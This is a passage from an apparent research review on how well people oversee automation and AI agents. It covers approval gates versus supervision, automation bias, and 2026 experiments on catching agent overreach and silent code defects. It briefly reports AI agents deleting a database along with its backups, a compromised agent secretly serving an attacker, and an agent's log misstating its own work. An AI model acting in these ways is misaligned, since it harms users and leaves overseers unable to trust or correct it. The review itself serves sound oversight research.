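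| Change in the experiment | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| The driver is looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The car gives an alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
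| The driver has already taken over once | 1.00 second faster |
| The alert is a sound instead of only a light or text | 1.41 seconds faster |

The estimates for closed eyes and for sound alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The time budget had one of the largest effects, with drivers taking longer when they had more time. An average takeover time therefore reflects how quickly drivers choose to respond as well as how quickly they can, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research separate the two.

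The average takeover time is also the wrong basis for deciding how much warning to give. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers can be much slower than the mean, and that collisions are the outliers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, likewise found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow drivers.

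In one of the experiments they list, older drivers took over in dense traffic after an average of 3.41 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about 2% of such drivers would not have touched the wheel or the brake after seven seconds, a time budget that researchers often use.

A driver who has taken over still needs time to avoid a collision. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10%. Another experiment in their review found that drivers needed at least four seconds between that input and the hazard to keep collisions down to a preset rate. With a seven-second budget, they would have to respond within three seconds, and on the same assumption about 55% of the older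 drivers would take longer.

Giving everyone much more time only partly solves the problem. Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, then deteriorate when it becomes too long, partly because drivers may treat an early alert as a false alarm. Individual studies recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The reviewers would prefer a car that predicts how long its driver will take and adds a buffer, but such predictions are still at an early stage.

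People may take over faster in real cars than in simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. Liang and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers had reported, and calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The drivers were presumably test drivers with their eyes on the road, so the gap may be due more to who was driving than to the simulators. Drivers in the meta-analysis who had to monitor the road also took over faster, in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 for those who could do something else.

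### Deciding when to step in

A driver who hears an alert knows to act, but many supervisors get no such signal and have to judge for themselves whether a situation has become bad enough to intervene. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with controllers intervening only in exceptional cases. Dekker and Woods tried out this arrangement with four experienced air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999).

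The six studied the rules of the future system and then sat together in front of a picture of a radar screen showing two crossing streams of traffic. An aircraft in one stream had lost its radio, and its altitude reports had stopped. Its pilot had announced a climb just before that, so nobody knew how high it was. The group also disagreed about whether it would land at the nearest airport or continue to its home base.

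One controller proposed taking control of every incoming aircraft at once and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. The group next considered making all pilots announce each manoeuvre before flying it, but one controller thought this would overload whoever was handling the emergency with messages. Controlling only the aircraft at the front would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled aircraft in the same airspace. A general warning seemed pointless because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group finally decided to leave it to the pilots.

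According to Dekker and Woods, controllers have to decide when to intervene, with how many aircraft, and how much authority to take back, and these decisions depend on one another. If controllers intervene early, they have to cover many aircraft because they cannot yet tell which ones are in danger. This overloads them and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. If they intervene late, they can focus on the right aircraft but have little time to do anything useful.

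The session had no hard time limit, so slowness cannot explain why experienced people could not agree on what to do. However, the six people discussed a single incident over a static picture, and a controller alone at a real screen would have had to choose something. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents in the same series, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the three decisions depend on one another.

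In their view, an automatic alarm does not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to set its threshold. A low threshold sets off the alarm before there is anything to see, while a high one leaves the controller to take over in the middle of a crisis. They recommend that automation continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before having to take over. They also do not expect experience to help much. A controller who intervenes early to prevent a collision never finds out whether it would have happened. After enough apparently needless interventions, the controller may start to wait longer, until a close call reverses the habit.

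An approval gate spares people the decision about when to act, but the approver still has to recognise a bad request.

### Pilots who had to give consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether airline pilots would refuse consent or intervene when they should. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The automation could carry out a clearance only with the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the display design.

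The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. What they missed depended on the type of conflict. An earlier paper on this work, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a rule or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the task in an undesirable way.

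Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how this happens in real flight computers. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, on the assumption that the pilot will want a new profile. If the new runway is right beside the original one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Pilots do not expect the deletion, so they often do not look for it.

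An approver can make the same mistake with an AI agent. The call that deleted PocketOS's database also made its backups unavailable, which an engineer approving "delete this volume" would have had no reason to expect. Reading the request more carefully would not have helped, because it did not mention the backups. Olson and Sarter similarly attribute the pilots' misses to poor feedback from the displays and difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. A better gate would list everything an action will change, including changes the user did not request.

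People can still miss an error in a list that is hard to read. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer missed the error on it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

The pilots' trust in air traffic control and in the automation also mattered. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on conflict detection by pilots, found that poor detection went with high trust in air traffic control, as one might expect, but also with low trust in the automation. Over-reliance on machines therefore cannot fully explain unsafe approvals. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation spent their attention on whether it was working and had less left for whether the clearance made sense.

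A 1999 simulator study that Olson describes also bears on how much work the approver should do. Pilots received clearances as digital messages, and an automatic function could load them straight into the aircraft's systems. Pilots with this function knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then began to climb, some responded late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in an altitude is tedious, but it makes the pilot read the number. This supports the FAA's advice that automation should at most suggest actions in risky tasks.

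In an earlier survey by Olson and Sarter, most of the 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was that it left them in control. They shifted towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was high, or the task was not very important.

The shift makes sense for trivial tasks, where it saves effort. Under time pressure, though, the pilot gives up the chance to refuse just when a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed. But in the experiment, consent also offered less protection when time was short, so pilots who keep it may gain less than they think. In the survey, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point. Preferring to be asked for consent does not mean that a pilot will judge the request well, so the survey alone cannot show that consent is safer.

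### Consent and exception on the same task

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements directly by having the same people work under both. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones on a mission to find targets. They worked by hand, under management by consent and under management by exception. The software's advice was always correct for half of them and correct 95% of the time for the rest. The participants didn't know in advance how reliable it was.

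Consent had some clear performance advantages over both other arrangements. Exception was supposed to be less demanding when one person managed several drones, so this result counts in favour of approval gates. The effect on operators' own ratings of workload, awareness and trust was less consistent, and depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

The drone experiment had just twelve participants, and only about half of them ever received bad advice. The four drones also produced a modest number of requests, all about the same kind of task. An operator with 40 drones, or an engineer with 40 agents, might have to answer so quickly that consent lost its advantage. Olson and Sarter's findings on time pressure suggest that it would, but the drone experiment did not test a heavy enough workload to find the point at which this happens.

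### Automation bias, alone and in pairs

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had no equally good way to fly without the automation, so it is hard to tell how many of their mistakes the automation caused. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared performance with and without automation by testing 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that half of the students had an automated aid. When the aid failed, their response rate was far lower than that of the students who had only their instruments.

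Skitka and colleagues divide such failures into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to an event because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it or despite contradictory information. Omission errors are the typical risk of supervision, and commission errors resemble unsafe approvals.

The aid also improved accuracy when it worked properly. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same research programme, found that on those events people with the aid responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without it. If accuracy fell by 40 percentage points whenever the aid failed, the aid would still raise average accuracy as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in nine.

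However, an average is a poor guide when some events are irreversible. With the aid, people respond correctly slightly more often to ordinary events, but much less often to the events it misses. If the missed events are the ones that can destroy a database or an aircraft, a company could be worse off even if its average improves.

Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch mistakes. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, using both students and professional pilots. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation did not flag, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

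The two members may overlook the same things because they look at the same displays, or each may become less careful because someone else is there. In the cost example, where a single approver misses 40% of harmful actions, each member of a pair with independent errors would have to miss about 63% for the pair to do no better, which would be a large drop in effort.

The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. Giving crew members different evidence helps if they tend to miss the same things, but if they relax because others are present, it would be better for each to answer alone, without knowing that anyone else will check. The crews in these experiments worked side by side, so their results give reason for caution about monitoring together but do not rule out a benefit from separate reviews.

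Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. This is plausible, because a trained person can check wrong advice but gets no cue when the aid misses an event. For an organisation that can train its staff, this is a modest argument for approval gates over supervision. It applies only when the approval request contains the information that would expose the error, and in Olson and Sarter's implementation conflicts the request often lacked it.

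### Rare dangers and frequent test failures

Training may also fade when people rarely have anything to refuse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for a target among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

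An approver of agent actions may see harmful requests less often than that. The 60% catch rate in the cost example came from an experiment in which bad requests were common. If rarity cuts the odds of catching a harmful action as much as it did for Wolfe's participants, by a factor of almost six, the catch rate would fall from 60% to about 21%. The loss at which a gate pays for itself would then rise from about $1,400 to more than $10,000. This estimate is rough because it applies a result about pictures to permission requests. It also keeps the watcher's catch rate at 15%, although rarity should make watchers worse too.

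Part of the effect may come from haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People who say "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start to answer before they have finished looking. At an approval gate, a short delay between approval and action would give the approver the same chance to reconsider.

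In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found another partial remedy. Brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report rare targets, whereas several other methods failed. A company could do something similar by occasionally sending its approvers a harmless test request that they ought to refuse, and telling them afterwards whether they did.

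Failures are more frequent in the experiments with pilots and drivers than in real use, because researchers cannot wait years for one. Even the better software in the 1992 gauge experiment left 12 malfunctions an hour for the person to catch, and every one of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict. People in simulators also usually know that something will go wrong, and they get practice at dealing with it. In the meta-analysis, drivers took over one second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. A driver who gets a first takeover request after two uneventful years has neither advantage. In this respect, catch rates from simulators are probably too high.

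On the other hand, the lack of real consequences could make experiments overstate how often people miss malfunctions. A student who loses nothing by missing a simulated malfunction may not try as hard as a pilot with passengers on board. Professional pilots made the same kinds of errors as students in Skitka and colleagues' crew experiments, so lack of skill is not the explanation, but the professionals had nothing to lose either. A simulator cannot measure how much real danger improves attention.

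Short sessions affect the comparison between the two designs as well as the absolute numbers. The performance of Mackworth's watchers declined within an hour, and that of the gauge monitors within about 20 minutes, so an ordinary session is long enough to expose the main weakness of supervision. Approval fatigue develops only after a long run of harmless requests, and the habit of saying yes may take weeks to form, which is longer than any of the consent experiments lasted. The advantage that Ruff and colleagues found for consent is therefore probably smaller for someone who has approved requests every working day for a year.

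## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Most people who oversee AI agents have no training for it, and the agent may do something different every time. In a few minutes, an agent can book a ride, pay for it and message somebody. The main experiments on this kind of oversight date from 2025 and 2026. They are small, nearly all use simulated tasks, and most sessions lasted an hour or less. But they test the kinds of request that agents make, so they are better evidence than cockpit studies of what share of an agent's harmful actions a person catches.

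### Approving every action, some actions, or writing rules

The 60% catch rate in the cost example comes from an experiment that Yan ran in August 2026. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each followed a scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach:

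- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- buying $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- announcing the trip in a public post
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages

Everyone saw the same plain descriptions under one of three designs. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions in advance. It let eight run and sent ten to the person, including all seven that were overreach. Each person in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

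| | Approving every action | Model-screened approval | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model forwarded every overreach action to a person, so its own errors did no harm, and every miss in the second group was an action that a person approved. Screening saved each person 22 seconds. It also left them only three harmless requests to answer instead of 11. They spent longer on each request, 12 seconds rather than eight, but blocked slightly less overreach. The gap of about six points could easily be chance in groups of this size, but the result doesn't support the idea that fewer requests automatically make approvers more careful. Eighteen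 actions may be too few to cause approval fatigue, in which case the screening had none to relieve.

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-screened group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

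The rules failed mainly because most of them just sent each action back to the person to decide. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules of this kind, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their rules blocked 31, let 15 through and sent the other 199 back as requests. People approved 133 of these requests, or two thirds.

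This high approval rate is partly a selection effect, because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could ban it, which left more permissive people to answer requests about it. Selection cannot explain all of it, since the 133 approvals are still 54% of all 245 overreach actions, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. The experiment does not show why, but writing rules may have made people feel that they had already protected themselves. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they let through.

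People were also stricter in advance than at the moment of decision. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them about similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a person answered "never" to the general question, then chose an "ask" rule and received a request for the matching overreach. They approved 24 of those requests. For actions that a user never needs, deciding beforehand is therefore safer. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but only ten of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". When they wrote the rule, they could not know that "never" would block nothing useful, and "never" rules elsewhere blocked 11 required actions across the group.

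The 60% is hard to interpret because overreach is not always harmful. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 allowed the call to the airport, which many users would probably welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Twenty-two of the 34 (65%) refused the permanent deletion, which is closest to the irreversible actions that matter most here, and 27 refused the public post, which others could read before anyone took it down. A catch rate of about 60% is therefore a fair summary for this experiment, even for the less reversible actions.

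Yan assigned only the first participants to groups at random, then put all later recruits into the group with standing rules because it was too small. That group had 16 people in the original random sample, and their rate of blocking overreach was already 25 points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, so the late recruits do not explain the poor result. The more serious limits, shared with the simulator studies, are that 39% of the actions were overreach, far more than in real use, and that participants had no money or files of their own at stake.

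### What an approver can see

Some requests look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better prompt would help with such cases. Eighty unpaid volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four prompts, with 20 people per prompt.

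| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log version, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

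With the fullest prompt, people made fewer than half as many unsafe approvals as with the plain one, but they took twice as long and refused slightly more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last prompt contained no more facts than the log, but it linked the relevant steps in one statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." People still had to judge whether this broke the user's instructions.

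It remains uncertain whether the arrangement itself prevents unsafe approvals. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the linked statement than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The time saving of about five seconds per decision is somewhat better established. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

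With the harm rate, hourly pay and cost of a wrong refusal used in the cost example from the theory of gates, the fullest prompt, which is slower, adds about $0.40 to the cost of each request compared with the plain one, but the approver catches another 31% of the harmful actions. The extra evidence is worth its cost when a harmful action would lose more than about $1,300, which is close to the loss that justified having a gate. A company with good reason to gate an action can therefore usually justify showing the approver how the action came about. For trivial requests, the extra evidence would only add to the approver's fatigue. People with the fullest prompt rated their workload at 43 on a standard scale, compared with 27 for the plain one.

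The linked statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with the log and seven of 30 with the linked statement. The statement also depends on software that tracks where each file's contents came from, and in a separate software test this tracker failed to flag about one violation in ten. Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to a confidently worded but wrong statement, the case where automation bias would do the most damage.

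Olson and Sarter's pilots also lacked information that would have exposed a conflict. Hossain's study adds evidence that approvers use such information when they get it, although half of the requests its volunteers reviewed were bad, so they had good reason to read closely.

### Displays that make people faster and surer

A quicker check is not necessarily more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that combines a live view with approvals. In the first study, people used the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, collect tuna recipes and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They could watch the agent, take over the browser and correct its plan.

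With all these controls, people working with the agent still got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. One person ordering a pizza believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the cart, although there were only two. An agent's account of its own work is poor evidence for catching its mistakes, which is why Hossain's prompt uses a separate record of what the tools did.

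The second study asked people to judge finished answers using three different summaries. When the answer was wrong, they recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough, because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Their explanation is plausible, because an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still read the price for the wrong day.

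For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 people these figures are imprecise, but they show how a better-looking display can mislead the company that buys it. The company can easily see that reviews are faster and reviewers are satisfied, but it discovers missed errors only when somebody checks the work again.

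In Hossain's experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better as the prompt improved. One possible reason is that Hossain's prompt showed a specific prohibition beside the facts that might violate it, while the checklist covered every requirement of an open-ended search. A page of ticked boxes could therefore reassure people about a point that no box covered. This suggests that, for an irreversible action, a request that shows the specific limit at stake is better than a general report that all is well.

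### Confident people and silent defects

An experiment with programmers shows more precisely where checking goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote directly into the file, and the person could read, test or change the code before handing it on. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

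People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Few of them had been idle. The researchers followed each of the 71 cases through the stages of checking:

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| The person did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
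| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes. They missed the most defects by checking the wrong thing. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have returned to zero. Asking someone to "review carefully" is unlikely to help with such a defect unless they know what could go wrong. It would be more useful to tell them which requirement nobody has tested yet.

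Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Companies may therefore do better to pick approvers for their knowledge of databases or accounts than for their familiarity with agents.

Results also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement, but the result is still encouraging for using test requests with feedback, which also helped people searching for rare targets in pictures.

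If people check an agent's work more carefully after seeing it fail, the effect may fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If this pattern is real, an approver who has just caught a bad request could become less careful again after the next good one. But the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and participants overall fixed as many silent defects before a visible failure as after it. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

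The success rate also depended heavily on the defect, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the billing task, so a different set of six tasks could have produced a very different average. Every catch rate in these studies has the same limitation, including the 60% in the cost example.

### Noticing that an agent works for someone else

A compromised agent, which follows an attacker's instructions while appearing to help its user, is harder to catch than the agents in the programming experiment, which only made mistakes. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents. Each person did three tasks from a set of nine everyday and professional ones, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the work and asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual.

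Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something. The rate was 20.0% for people with a constant reminder on the screen, 25.0% for people who got an interrupting alert when the agent's output was suspicious, and 14.1% overall. These figures are generous because they count people who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% of the disclaimer group and 17.2% of the alert group could say what had gone wrong.

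The differences between the warnings are less certain than these percentages suggest, because Li and colleagues give the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. They also emphasise that technical professionals did worse than other users, but in the disclaimer group this was 6.8% of 69 people against 9.6% of 114, a difference of a few individuals. This finding also conflicts with the clearer benefit of skill among the programmers.

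The low rate in the alert group is the most discouraging result for supervision. The alert interrupted people at the right moment, and three quarters still noticed nothing. Much depended on how easily they could check the agent's work. For a web search, the alert raised the detection rate from 9.8% to 50%. For email, where the compromised agent disclosed private information and the harm was hardest to undo, it raised the rate only from 9.3% to 15%.

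Reminders and alerts could even backfire. Many people who saw them and still missed the attack came away trusting the agent more, and some said the warnings had made them feel safer. Three quarters of the participants had said beforehand that they could recognise problems with AI, but confidence was again a poor guide, as those with high confidence noticed no more than those with low confidence.

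The overall rate of 14.1% happens to be close to the 15% that the cost example assumed for a watcher, but the two numbers measure different things. People who notice something odd may not stop it, so the share of attacks that these people would have stopped is probably lower. But the attacks were designed to escape notice, unlike an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

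Websites also try to steer whoever uses them, with pre-ticked boxes, hidden terms or false claims of scarcity. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well people avoid such designs alone and when overseeing an agent. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator doing eight others. They could pause the recording at any time. Letting it run counted as approval, and skipping the task as an objection.

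People avoided 72% of manipulations when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent, averaged over 16 kinds of manipulation. The avoidance rate was higher with oversight for ten kinds, the same for four and lower for two. With oversight, it rose from 33% to 80% for boxes ticked in advance but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that made people believe they had to register. Only about 11 people faced each manipulation in each condition, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points.

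The agent may deserve much of the credit for this result, which appears to be the best for supervision in any of these experiments. In an earlier phase, Operator had worked through the same pages with nobody watching. It avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people oversaw it, the avoidance rate was at least 90% for each of the 11 it had avoided alone, but only 25% to 82% for the five where its own safeguards had left the decision to the user.

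People also saw less of the page when they supervised the agent. Several looked only at the product it had picked and never considered the alternatives, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. People reported no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Caution protected them more than recognizing manipulation did. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping early is a good habit before an irreversible action, but participants lost nothing by it in this experiment, because nobody needed the purchase or had to explain to a manager why it had not gone through.

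The recordings limit what the experiment can show about timing, because a viewer can pause a video at any point and lose nothing.

### What the studies measure

The success rates in these experiments range from below 10% to 85%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What the person did | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Approved or denied every action before it ran | Refusing overreach | 60% |
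| Hossain and colleagues | Approved or denied single requests | Refusing a request that broke the user's instructions | 45% with the plain prompt, 76% with the fullest |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Judged a finished answer | Recognising that it was wrong | 39% to 65% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checked code before handing it on | Fixing a silent defect | 39% |
| Li and colleagues | Worked with a compromised agent | Reporting afterwards that something seemed unusual | 9% to 25% |
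| Tang and colleagues | Watched a recording and could pause or skip it | Avoiding a manipulation | 85% |

People mostly did better when they had to answer a question about one particular action than when they had to notice a problem unprompted. We would expect this if approval gates catch more than supervision does, and it agrees with the drone experiment in which operators did better under management by consent. However, the difference between Yan's rate and Li's doesn't measure the advantage of a gate, because Yan's participants read honest descriptions of actions that were plainly outside the task, while Li's faced agents that concealed what they were doing. A gate might not have helped Li's participants, because the request could have been misleading.

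*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, which has to use the same agent and the same tasks. In the study, 48 people oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the user divided the work with the agent and how closely the user stayed involved. The agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

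The choice of strategy thus affected what people were exposed to more reliably than their ability to correct it. This suggests that some of the benefit of asking first comes from changing what the agent sets out to do, before anyone has to catch a mistake. In interviews, Chen and colleagues also found that people intervened when they could see that a particular moment called for their judgement, and that having a control was not enough on its own. None of the four strategies received the best participant ratings on every measure.

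None of these experiments randomly assigned people to supervise an agent live or to approve its actions, and compared how often each group prevented the same irreversible action. No other published experiment appears to have done so. Yan's three designs all relied on approval for most of the overreach, and Hossain's four prompts were all approval gates. Everyone in Tang's experiment oversaw the agent in the same way. The catch rates for watchers and approvers in the cost comparison therefore come from different people doing different tasks.

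Such an experiment would need few participants if the difference were as large as the cost example assumes. If watchers stopped 15% of harmful actions and approvers stopped 60%, with one harmful action per person, fewer than 20 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If rare dangers and routine approvals reduced the approvers' rate to 25%, each group would need about 250 people. The main difficulty is time, because testing approval fatigue properly would require each person to answer hundreds of harmless requests before the harmful one. None of these experiments asked anyone to answer more than 18 requests.

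## Records of oversight in daily use

People who use coding agents at work may answer more approval requests in a day than anyone answered in the experiments, and their own files are at risk. The companies that make these agents can count the requests and the answers. Hospitals have collected similar data on drug alerts for much longer. Such records can show how oversight changes over months, but they rarely show whether a particular approval was a mistake.

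### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic warned that so many requests lead to approval fatigue, and built a classifier to answer them for the user.

The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that users are inattentive, because it combines answers to harmless and harmful requests. Suppose users answer 10,000 requests, ten of which are harmful, and refuse 700. The approval rate is 93% whether those refusals include all ten harmful requests or none of them, so it does not measure how much harm the gate stopped.

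The people in Yan's experiment who answered a request for every action would also look careless by this measure. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, people who answered as they did would approve 94% of all requests while refusing 60% of the harmful ones. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse, and a company cannot calculate this from its logs unless it knows which requests were harmful.

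A very attentive user might approve more than 93% of requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical batch of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. Codex could carry out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it may work without asking. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user with a request for approval, but an automatic reviewer handled them instead and refused seven. If the reviewer was roughly right, a perfect approver would have approved about 99% of the 720.

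More recent approval rates are higher. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a rate of 97%, but noted that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that in one week the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of these requests. The rise from 93% to 97% in Claude Code could mean that approval has become more of a habit, but a better model would also make fewer requests that users should refuse.

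These rates leave out users who have turned approval requests off. In the same week, 13.4% of Kiro sessions began with a setting that lets every tool run without approval. If the most impatient users choose this setting, the people who still see requests are more careful than the average user.

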